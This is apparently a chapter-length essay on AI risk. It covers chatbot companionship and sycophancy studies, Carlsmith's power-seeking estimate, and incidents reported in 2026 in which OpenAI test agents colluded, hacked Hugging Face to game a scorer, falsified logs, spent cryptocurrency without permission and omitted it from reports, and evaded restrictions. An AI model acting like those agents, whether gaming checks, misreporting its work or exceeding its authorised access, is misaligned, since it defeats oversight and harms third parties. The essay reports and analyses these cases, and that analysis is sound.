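A longer study followed people who had already chosen companion chatbots. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with fictional characters, mentors and romantic partners. About a year later they reached 439 of them again. People who used chatbots more intensively at that point spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. With everything measured in standard deviations, the link through in-person contact is the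 product of the two associations:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02.

Someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average would therefore have lower well-being by about a fiftieth of a standard deviation through this route. Chatbots may not cause even this small difference. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use and contact with people in the same survey, so they can't tell whether chatbot use reduced contact or people with less contact turned to chatbots.

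Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, came closer to establishing cause and effect by randomly assigning 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and saw people in person more often, while their working hours did not clearly change. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

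Most of these participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. When Zhao and colleagues asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, about 8% of the answers described turning to people for help or company that AI would otherwise have provided. Some had asked relatives for recipes. A chatbot can apparently reduce human contact without imitating friendship, by answering practical questions that people would otherwise ask each other.

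But the experiment has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness. The two-week group could earn $80 for staying off AI and the others less than $6. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, although the results were similar when Zhao and colleagues corrected for this. They found no significant effect on mood or broader well-being. The result is a good reason to take displacement seriously, but the measured effect is small.

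### Losing the desire for other people

In paragraph 100 of *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Leo says he thinks simulated care is especially risky where people lack real relationships. The main danger he sees is that they may gradually lose "the very desire to form genuine human connections". He is less worried that they will mistake a chatbot for a person.

Loneliness scores are a poor test of this prediction. Psychologists commonly define loneliness as the gap between the contact someone wants and the contact she has. If she wants five good conversations a week and has two, a chatbot could close the gap by giving her the confidence to start three more or by reducing the number she wants to two. Her loneliness would fall either way, but Leo would be right only in the second case. By this definition, heavy users who say they are lonely still want more contact than they have, so their loneliness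 is not a sign that they have stopped wanting company.

Researchers could test Leo's prediction directly by giving some isolated people a companion chatbot and others none, preferably for a year or more. They would ask both groups at intervals how much they wanted to see other people, and give them real opportunities to do so, such as an invitation to lunch. The prediction would hold if the chatbot users came to want less contact and turned down more invitations than the other group. The result would be more worrying if the effect continued after they gave up the chatbot.

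None of these experiments did that. Guingrich and Graziano measured people's desire to connect, but as a characteristic that might influence the chatbot's effects, not as something the chatbot might change. Zhang and colleagues recorded how much time people spent together, which can fall for many reasons besides a loss of interest. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025) asked people after a month whether they expected to miss their AI, and let them say goodbye to it before the servers shut down. These are measures of attachment to a machine, and someone can miss a chatbot and still want friends.

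The most relevant finding may be from Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), who report in the title of a preprint that sycophantic AI makes dealing with people feel more effortful and less satisfying. If that effect lasts, it could begin to make people want less human company. Zhao and colleagues' experiment suggests otherwise, because people who lost their AI assistants soon saw more of each other. But those participants had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week and had mostly used it for work. They are not the isolated people Leo had in mind, so his prediction remains untested.

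### Ownership of one's judgements

Someone can keep all her friends and still let a chatbot decide what she thinks of them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. Someone's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so they mainly counted conversations with the potential to distort the user's beliefs, judgements or actions.

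Daniel's conversation about his brother would probably qualify in two ways. The chatbot confirmed his false belief about the missing money and helped write a letter he might not have written himself. If it had also told him that his brother was a bad man and he had believed it, he would have let it make a moral judgement for him.

Anthropic used two of its own models to sort the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. If the rating was moderate or severe, it also looked for evidence that a distortion had taken place, such as a user's regret. Anthropic reports severe potential in about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. The third column below converts these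 rates to conversations per million.

| Possible distortion | What counted as severe | Severe cases per million conversations | Cases per million with evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 770 | 480 |
| Value judgement | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 480 | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions and actions to the AI | 170 | 180 |

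The last column also covers moderate cases, so it can exceed the third. One conversation can appear in several rows, so the number with at least one severe rating is between 770 in a million, if the rows overlap completely, and about 1,410, if they don't overlap. Mild cases were much more common, at 14,000 to 20,000 in a million for each kind of distortion. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would involve severe potential to distort beliefs.

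A low rate per conversation can also conceal a high rate per person. If every conversation carried the same 0.076% chance of severe potential to distort beliefs, someone who had three conversations a day would have 1,095 in a year. Her chance of at least one severe case would be

1 − (1 − 0.00076)¹⁰⁹⁵ ≈ 0.57.

The figure for most people is probably far lower, because the risk varies by topic and user. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% about software development. The rates were also higher among users who seemed vulnerable or who treated the AI as an authority. A small number of people may therefore account for many of the cases, but Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not count the people involved.

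In the worst conversations about beliefs, the chatbot told users that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. It endorsed what users already suspected more often than it invented facts, and their suspicions usually grew as the conversation went on. Other users asked for complete romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and sent them almost unchanged. Some regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". Such remarks directly report a loss of ownership of one's actions, but they come from very few conversations.

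The numbers are rough. Opus's grade was within one level of a human rater's in more than 95% of test cases, but on a four-level scale this leaves room to confuse moderate cases with severe ones. Errors matter more when the cases being counted are rare. If the model wrongly graded one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, it would produce about 500 false alarms in a million. The figures for distortions that actually happened are more likely to be too low, since someone who regrets a letter a week later may never tell the chatbot. All the figures describe a single company's product.

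Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 other interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only where there was evidence, often an expression of regret, that users had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own. People who choose to rate a chatbot may not be typical, but the pattern is plausible, because users who have come to believe something false don't know it is false and so have no reason to complain. This supports one premise of the human-risk argument, that people can be content with an exchange that harms them, and it means that user satisfaction is weak evidence of safety.

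Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models changed, the users changed, or only the mix of users who left ratings changed.

Their definition also leaves out a kind of skill loss that worries Eisikovits and Vallor. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by her own values. Forgetting how to navigate by the stars doesn't count if she has satellite navigation. The study therefore can't show whether people are getting worse at judging for themselves. It also doesn't compare chatbots with other sources of advice. Friends also take sides, call former partners narcissists and suggest what to put in a message, and a loyal friend might have told Daniel much the same about his brother.

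## How technical failure could cause catastrophe

The usual argument that a fault in training could end with people losing control of their future has five steps. Training rewards an imperfect measure of what developers want, the system learns a different goal from the one they intended, tests fail to reveal the difference, the system's greater ability and access increase the damage it can do, and people fail to correct the problem in time. Researchers have demonstrated the first two steps in simple video games. Whether people correct the problem in time depends as much on companies and governments as on machines.

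### From a faulty reward to a loss of control

Developers often can't measure exactly what they want, so they reward something easier to measure, called a proxy. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program they had trained on a boat-racing game. They wanted it to win races, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course, so they rewarded points. The program circled in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

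A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded a program for reaching a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it somewhere else, the program often ran straight past it to the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, so nothing in training had favoured the goal of getting the coin.

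If Langosco and colleagues had left the coin at the right-hand end in their tests as well, the program would have passed them all. More capable systems may also recognise that they are being tested. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists a system's awareness of whether it is in training or in real use as one precondition for catastrophe. The Russian magazine Эксперт, in *Топ-5 киберугроз* ("Top five cyber threats"), cites a warning from the International AI Safety Report that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them. This makes a good test result weaker evidence of good behaviour later.

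The boat's bad strategy did no harm outside the game. An AI agent can do more damage because it can use tools such as a browser or a command line. The Indian Express' *AI's real danger is not the future* describes an agent clearing temporary files for a Bengaluru project that records old inscriptions. A faulty command began deleting the project's records, and about 15% were lost. The cause was a simple mistake, and the agent had no goal of its own. The size of the loss depended on how much the agent was allowed to delete.

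People who fear catastrophe worry about systems that would use such access strategically. The philosopher Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. A capable planner with the wrong goal might therefore acquire them and resist attempts to stop it, even without any malice. He contrasts such a system, which would work against the people trying to contain it, with contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist.

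Some writers make the same point by comparing humans with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can control many aspects of how they build AI.

Carlsmith also expects people to notice and contain many early failures. Companies might recall products and governments might pass laws, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors. But a safer system may cost more or do less, which would put a careful company behind a reckless one. If AI speeds up AI research, people will have less time to learn from each failure. And a system with long-term goals might behave well for years, until misbehaving became worth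 the risk. Carlsmith points to climate change as a case where warnings weren't enough, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith turned the argument into six premises about the world by 2070. They concern systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion. The systems would also make plans, and understand how gaining power would help those plans succeed. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true, so the chance of the whole chain is

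*P*(1) × *P*(2 | 1) × *P*(3 | 1, 2) × … × *P*(6 | 1, …, 5),

where the bar means "given".

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look worth using | 40% | 20.8% |
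| 4. Some of those in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

His original answer was therefore about 5%. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for each premise. He had always described the numbers as unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

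Such chains can make a disaster look less likely than it is. Suppose there is an even chance that controlling AI is hard. If it is hard, two premises each have a 90% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each premise has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying those figures gives a 25% chance that both are true. But if the first premise turns out to be true, control is probably hard, which raises the chance of the second to 82% and the correct answer to 41%. Carlsmith asked for conditional probabilities to avoid this mistake, but he admits that people struggle to fully imagine that an earlier premise has come true. People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain, and ten steps at 90% each come to only 35%. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of his premises were false, so he regards his estimate as a lower bound for disasters of this kind.

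A chain of premises can also make a disaster look too likely if one premise combines several claims. Carlsmith's fifth premise covers gaining resources, escaping detection, outcompeting human organisations and defeating attempts to intervene. Someone who gave each of those four steps a 70% chance would get 24%, below Carlsmith's 40%. He acknowledges two broader reasons for doubt: detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he discusses AI with already worry about it. As a partial check, he compressed the argument into three premises and again got about 5%, but he had tried to keep his answers consistent, so the agreement adds little support.

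The calculation is more useful for showing where people disagree than for its total. Carlsmith invites readers to substitute their own forecasts of AI progress, which has been rapid since 2021. A reader who is now certain of the first premise but keeps Carlsmith's other original figures would get about 8%, or about 10% if also certain of the second. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether developers can make such systems safe and whether people can contain the ones that aren't.

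### Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger case

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have much less doubt. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. They argue that if anyone builds one with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

Like Leo XIV, Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that developers grow AI systems more than they build them. Training selects for behaviour that earns rewards, and the motives behind that behaviour can be strange. Their main comparison is with human evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked sugar because it supplied energy. Those ancestors' descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them, which would have been hard to predict from what evolution "rewarded". In the same way, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to end up with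 goals that have little to do with human welfare. It would then use the planet's resources for those goals, and people would die as a side effect or because they were in the way.

They don't claim to know how a superintelligence would win. Someone who plays chess against the best program can't predict its moves but can predict that they will lose. They also think humanity would get only one chance, because engineers normally improve a technology by studying its failures, and nobody would survive to study this one. So they want governments to agree to halt the development of superintelligence worldwide.

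Their claim assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence, while Carlsmith's 5% includes the chance that nobody builds even a weaker system by 2070. But if his first two premises are certain, his figure rises only to about 10%, so the disagreement is still large. They disagree partly about how well evolution predicts the results of training. Evolution had no foresight, whereas developers can inspect a model, change its training and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers can't read a model's goals well enough to know when they have succeeded.

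Carlsmith also disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how suddenly the danger would arrive. He thinks many systems could fall between one that is better than people and one that can do anything physically possible. If so, people would face increasingly severe failures and could learn from them. If a single step took AI from manageable to unstoppable, earlier successes would provide little protection. The possibility of such a step makes a halt much more attractive, but Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion follows only if the step is close to certain, and an argument from evolution can't show that it is.

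### The break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days. Two were from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one was from Redwood Research. The researchers published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

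OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking skills, each meant to work alone. An error in the test made some of their tasks impossible. According to METR, about 1,200 agents began to communicate on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about ways to cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and they seem to have done so mainly to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked so that they could pass. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would check how they had found their answers, but as METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check. If so, an earlier cheat would have been enough to pass, so the attack gained them nothing.

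Agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained false entries, all on a small scale. But in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, his own summary of the inquiry, Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool a scoring program. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model, with about 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigation was limited because the researchers used unreliable AI tools to sort the transcripts and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. The researchers also did not examine the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July.

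In the autumn, OpenAI disclosed four more cases and rated two of them "critical", according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one of the other two, an agent spent cryptocurrency without permission and left the payment out of its report, according to Ofonagoro (2026), *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) adds that the agent had questioned in its notes whether it was allowed to use the money. In one of the critical cases, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had refused its request. These agents were doing research or running errands, not taking hacking tests, so not all such behaviour can be blamed on tests that require it.

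OpenAI has a mixed record of noticing these events. The dates in the table come from Financiarul, Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* and Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | When OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | An agent researching spending on medicines opened private files on an Australian government portal | 11 August, 54 days later |
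| 26 June | An agent spent cryptocurrency that nobody had given it | September, more than two months later |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | 19 July, when it detected suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 September | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot despite restrictions | About 15 minutes later |

The September alert came quickly, and a person began examining it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run. It then paused training of its most advanced models. By the time Mint published *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity and expected its review of past records to take months.

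Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests worked as they should, since they revealed the problem before the public had the model.

Other companies had similar trouble. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the three intrusions by Anthropic's models happened during misconfigured evaluations, and Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth. In November, Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* described a Meta agent that read employees' private messages, which Meta called an isolated incident. It also described xAI agents that tried 31 times in five days to get into employees' accounts at a security company. All the attempts failed, and the security company had a reason to publicise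 them because it sells protection against AI agents.

### Human mistakes or misaligned systems?

California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). He also blamed a company culture that puts growth before safety (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). On this view the cause was human, because OpenAI set some agents impossible tasks, failed to keep them apart and did not notice what they were doing until the attack was over.

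OpenAI responded that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). That article also cautions that the roughly 80 incidents Bonta mentions are cases in which OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents, not 80 confirmed attacks.

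Bonta's list of mistakes explains why the agents were able to attack Hugging Face, but not why they did. A bank that leaves its vault open is careless, but most of its customers still wouldn't take the money. METR found agents that joined the attack even though they had recognised in their own reasoning that it was outside their task. A well-aligned agent in the same faulty test could have reported that its task was impossible, but according to The Indian Express, none of the agents alerted a human.

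Security therefore can't be the whole remedy. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Each new control has to withstand agents that are getting better at getting around it. But security matters a great deal, because a badly aligned agent that can't reach the internet is much less dangerous than one that can.

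The agents' behaviour probably has a human origin too. In a September essay quoted by Financiarul, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that OpenAI's scoring programs had rewarded cheating they failed to detect during training. The models would then have learned that cheating works, just as the boat learned to circle in the lagoon. This is a hypothesis, but scorers do miss a lot of cheating. Эксперт reports that at least 16% of the solutions that had passed on METR's longest tasks turned out on inspection to be cheating. If Bengio is right, the misalignment was one of OpenAI's mistakes, and whether the incident counts as human or technical depends on how far back one traces its causes.

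Legal responsibility is simpler. The security expert Bruce Schneier told the Daily Caller News Foundation that a dog's owner is responsible if it bites someone, and can't excuse himself by saying that it went rogue. Courts could reasonably apply the same rule to AI companies, which would give them a reason to be careful, but it wouldn't make AI systems any easier to train to behave safely.

### How far the incidents were from catastrophe

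None of the incidents caused anything close to the damage that Carlsmith's fourth premise requires, which is more than a trillion dollars. The agents at Hugging Face were pursuing a test score, and there is no sign that they sought lasting power. METR saw activity on the agents' message board drop sharply by the end of 13 July, after many of their runs had ended. OpenAI could still end the agents' runs, repair its systems and stop training the models.

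A failure can also be serious without causing physical destruction. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in November that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. He considers this a significant loss of control and thinks something similar could easily happen in financial markets. The incidents are the best evidence so far that capable systems can pursue unintended goals together, for days, against the interests of the company that made them. Before 2026, people could dismiss this possibility as speculation.

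Evidence for the early steps toward extinction doesn't establish the later ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that each step needs its own support. A disaster would have to spread, defeat efforts to stop it, and leave people unable to recover. People live in many places and circumstances, so even a worldwide collapse of communications or finance might leave many survivors. The paper treats a permanent loss of human influence as a separate possibility, which could happen without a sudden disaster.

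The incidents also bear on Carlsmith's argument, because he doubted his fourth premise partly on the expectation that people would respond to warnings before the damage became very large. The response so far includes paused training, new monitoring and a lawsuit, but new incidents followed. On 6 October, according to Financiarul, a model that OpenAI was using to check other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports about a test. On 18 November, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy someone's outgoing email, though it never ran them. These cases did less harm than the July attack, which may mean that the controls are improving, but they give little reason to think that developers have removed the models' tendency to act this way.

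The incidents are weaker evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim. They support the idea that training produces unwanted goals. But people survived these failures and learned from them, which doesn't show whether people would survive a failure by a far more capable system.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the best-known alternative in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, whose effects were enormous but took decades to spread and left people in charge. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. In slides with the same title and argument, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method from the products that use it, and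 both from the slower adaptation of people and institutions.

This slow spread gives people time to find faults. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that companies would give important decisions to a system that had not proved reliable in less important ones. They expect a program that followed its instructions in absurd or destructive ways to fail early, while the stakes were low. They also reject the idea that safety depends on giving a model perfect goals. Engineers already know how to limit a program's permissions, monitor it, audit it and switch it off, and they can do the same with AI.

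They therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand failures and recover from them. The Bengaluru project is doing this on a small scale by spending 1.5 million rupees on better backups. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) contrasts resilience with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands. The paper calls nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. It also argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse, but warns that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into such measures later.

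Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome, but they do not put probabilities on the alternatives. Even if AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the median outcome would not be one, so someone could accept both their forecast and Carlsmith's revised estimate. Their essay is a strong reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who think disaster is nearly certain, but it doesn't show that the risk is small enough to ignore.

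Other critics question whether AI spreads slowly. Scott Alexander replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that many professionals had begun to use chatbots for serious work without waiting for their institutions to approve. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens renewed the criticism and suggested that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, though that would not make it wrong.

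The July incident raises a harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. The agents gained access that nobody had given them while OpenAI was still testing them, so the slow adoption of AI products offered no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly answer that OpenAI had neglected the ordinary precautions they recommend, such as isolating programs properly and monitoring them, and the quicker alert in September suggests that such precautions help. But OpenAI failed to take them even though it had more expertise than almost any of its customers and strong reasons to avoid the embarrassment. Relying on ordinary engineering for safety requires people to do it well, while competition encourages them to hurry.

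The incidents are unlikely to settle the matter. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view and belief in superintelligence as rival worldviews, each almost self-evident to those who hold it. They were puzzled when readers adopted their view out of disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5, since one product is weak evidence about the next few decades. By the same reasoning, one alarming month shouldn't convert anyone to Yudkowsky and Soares's view. The trend could help distinguish the two. If unauthorised actions became rarer or easier to stop as models improved, Narayanan and Kapoor's case would be stronger. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, considers it possible that damaging AI incidents will become a lasting problem, which would fit neither a quick catastrophe nor a smooth adjustment.

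A normal technology can still do great harm. A favourable review in the legal journal Jotwell stresses that the essay's argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as misinformation, forged videos and job losses. Most of the human-risk claim can therefore stand even if one rejects the technical catastrophe. For example, someone can accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor write about superintelligence and still worry about how chatbots affect friendship.

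## Harms with both human and technical causes

Daniel's chatbot flattered him because of how its developers had trained it, and he and his brother stopped speaking. Researchers have studied both how training produces sycophancy and how it affects people, so it is a good test of whether AI's risks divide into human and technical ones. A harder test is gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, without any AI seizing power. This could happen even if every AI system did what its users wanted, yet the researchers who developed the idea think it could end in human extinction.

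### How a chatbot learns to flatter

Developers can't ask a person to rate every answer a chatbot gives during training. They therefore use people's ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, which predicts what raters would prefer. It gives each answer a score *r*. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

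Suppose two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and raters choose that one 55% of the time. The reward model will learn to score it about 0.2 higher, because ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2. The developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength *β* for departing from its earlier behaviour. In theory, this multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by *e*^(0.2/*β*). If the chatbot originally gave the two answers equally often, it will now agree with the user 55% of the time when *β* is 1, but 88% of the time when *β* is 0.1. Training can therefore turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot, although no rater asked for it.

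Sharma, Tong and colleagues provided the best-known evidence for this account in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they tested whether five chatbots gave answers that matched the user's views, deferred to the user on matters of fact or repeated the user's mistakes. Sycophancy was widespread, and both people and reward models often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer.

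In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that accidentally made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, flatter users so heavily that many complained or made fun of it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

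OpenAI's usual tests of the update had looked good, and users who tried it before its full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The sycophancy was a technical failure, since OpenAI had not intended it. There was also an institutional cause, because it reached the public after managers trusted favourable numbers over their own testers' unease. Better training or a rule that let worried testers delay a release might have prevented this.

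### Are the raters to blame?

Newer research suggests that much of the flattery begins before anyone rates an answer. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, examined three models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. After the usual training on text, example answers and preferences, two of the three had a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

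Yang and colleagues gave each copy three tests. In the first, a user objected to a correct answer about mathematics or medicine. In the second, a user described their opinions and asked the model to take a side. The third used requests for personal advice and measured, for example, how often the model validated the user's feelings or avoided giving direct guidance. These are the three models' average sycophancy scores.

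| Test | After predicting text | After imitating examples | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validates or spares the user | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase in the third test came when the models learned to imitate example answers. OLMo 3's score for siding with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% in its final training stage, although that stage rewarded checkable answers rather than raters' approval.

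The high scores in the first column should be interpreted with some caution. A model that has only learned to predict text isn't trying to please anyone, and it may abandon a correct answer because it is easily confused. Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern in each model's internal activity that accompanied agreement with the user, then measured how strongly different training datasets activated it. The datasets that activated it most all consisted of example answers. The researchers treat this finding as suggestive because the measurement can't prove that those datasets caused the behaviour.

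If Yang and colleagues are right, companies can't blame only the public's taste for flattery, since developers choose the example answers. But the three models are small, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and the study did not test a reward from live users like the one OpenAI blamed. Both accounts could be true, since example answers could make a chatbot sycophantic and a badly designed reward could then increase the sycophancy.

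Better models won't necessarily be less sycophantic. Early tests by Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which asking "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. It also warns that results can vary substantially with wording, such as whether the user asks a question or makes a claim. Researchers usually have another AI model score the answers, often without checking whether people would consider the same answers sycophantic. Scores from different tests therefore can't show whether chatbots in general are becoming more or less sycophantic.

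### Flattery in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, examined how flattery affects people's relationships. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. One set of questions consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be at fault, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of the posts.

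The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked whether it was acceptable to hang rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park hadn't provided bins.

The human figure for these posts is 0% because Cheng and colleagues picked only posts that the forum had condemned. Individual readers would sometimes have sided with the writer, so the true gap between models and people is probably smaller. The tests also took place between March and August 2025, so the models are now old.

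Three experiments with 2,405 people then measured the effects. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, making things better or changing their own behaviour. The table shows how much the flattering replies changed these ratings compared with the critical ones.

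| Experiment | Feeling of being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or neutral style (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Flattery had similar effects whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI, so Dennett's proposal to label AI output would do little against this harm. A colder, more machine-like style made no significant difference either. Flattery may have had these effects because the flattering chatbot talked less about the other person in the conflict and their perspective.

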